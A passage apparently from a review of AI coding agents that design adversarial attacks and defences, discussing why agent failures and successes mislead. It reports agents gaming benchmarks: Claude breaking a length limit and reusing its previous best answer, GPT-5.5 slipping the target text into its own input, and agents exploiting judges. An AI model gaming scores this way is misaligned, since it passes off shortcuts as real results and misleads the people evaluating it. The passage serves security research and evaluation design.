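Agents can also write defences, so easier design could help defenders too, but the evidence for this is thin so far. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security*, Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let coding agents revise attacks and defences for robot software over eight generations. The defending agents found fixes that restored particular tasks, but these did not accumulate into lasting robustness.

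### Failures and successes that mislead

An agent's failure to break a defence is weak evidence that the defence is robust. Ensemble everything everywhere is one of the weaker of the 51 defences, and experts brought its accuracy below 20%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on lowered it from 85.2% to 83.7%. Another implementation, DISCO, classified only 8.9% of the images correctly before any attack, so something was probably wrong with the setup.

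*Claudini* argues that every new defence should at least have to survive attacks designed by agents. That is a sensible requirement, but passing it doesn't prove that a defence is robust. The test also suits some defences better than others, because an agent needs a score that shows small improvements. *Claudini*'s tasks provided one because the target had to produce one exact output. If an unreliable judge scored text for harmfulness instead, an agent would probably learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

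Training data could inflate an agent's score, because researchers had already published attacks on several of the AutoAdvExBench defences and the model may have seen them. In 2025, Carlini and colleagues doubted that this mattered much, because success rates were low and giving the agent the published attack made little difference. Both reasons are weaker for a model that can make better use of what it has read, so a high score today would be more convincing on defences published after the model's training ended. The source of the attack doesn't matter to a tester who only wants to know whether a defence is broken.

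Agents also find ways to raise the score without doing the task. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) reports that agents have reached almost perfect scores on some benchmarks this way, and recommends treating the benchmark as a system under attack. In one *Claudini* run, after about 95 versions, Claude began breaking the length limit and starting each search from its previous best answer. The practice score improved a lot, but the results on unseen inputs did not.

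Testing on unseen inputs doesn't catch every shortcut. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found a way to put the text it was supposed to make the model output into its own input, which the practice task allowed. This gave the lowest loss of any agent, even on unseen targets, because the loophole was in the task rather than the particular examples. The researchers told the agent not to use the shortcut and left that version out of their main comparison. On Meta-SecAlign, it did worse than the best of the earlier programs.

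AutoAdvExBench is harder to cheat because a tester can compare every image the agent returns with the original and run the defence on it. The tester has to run these checks where the agent can't change them, enforce the pixel limit, and use the defence's unmodified code.
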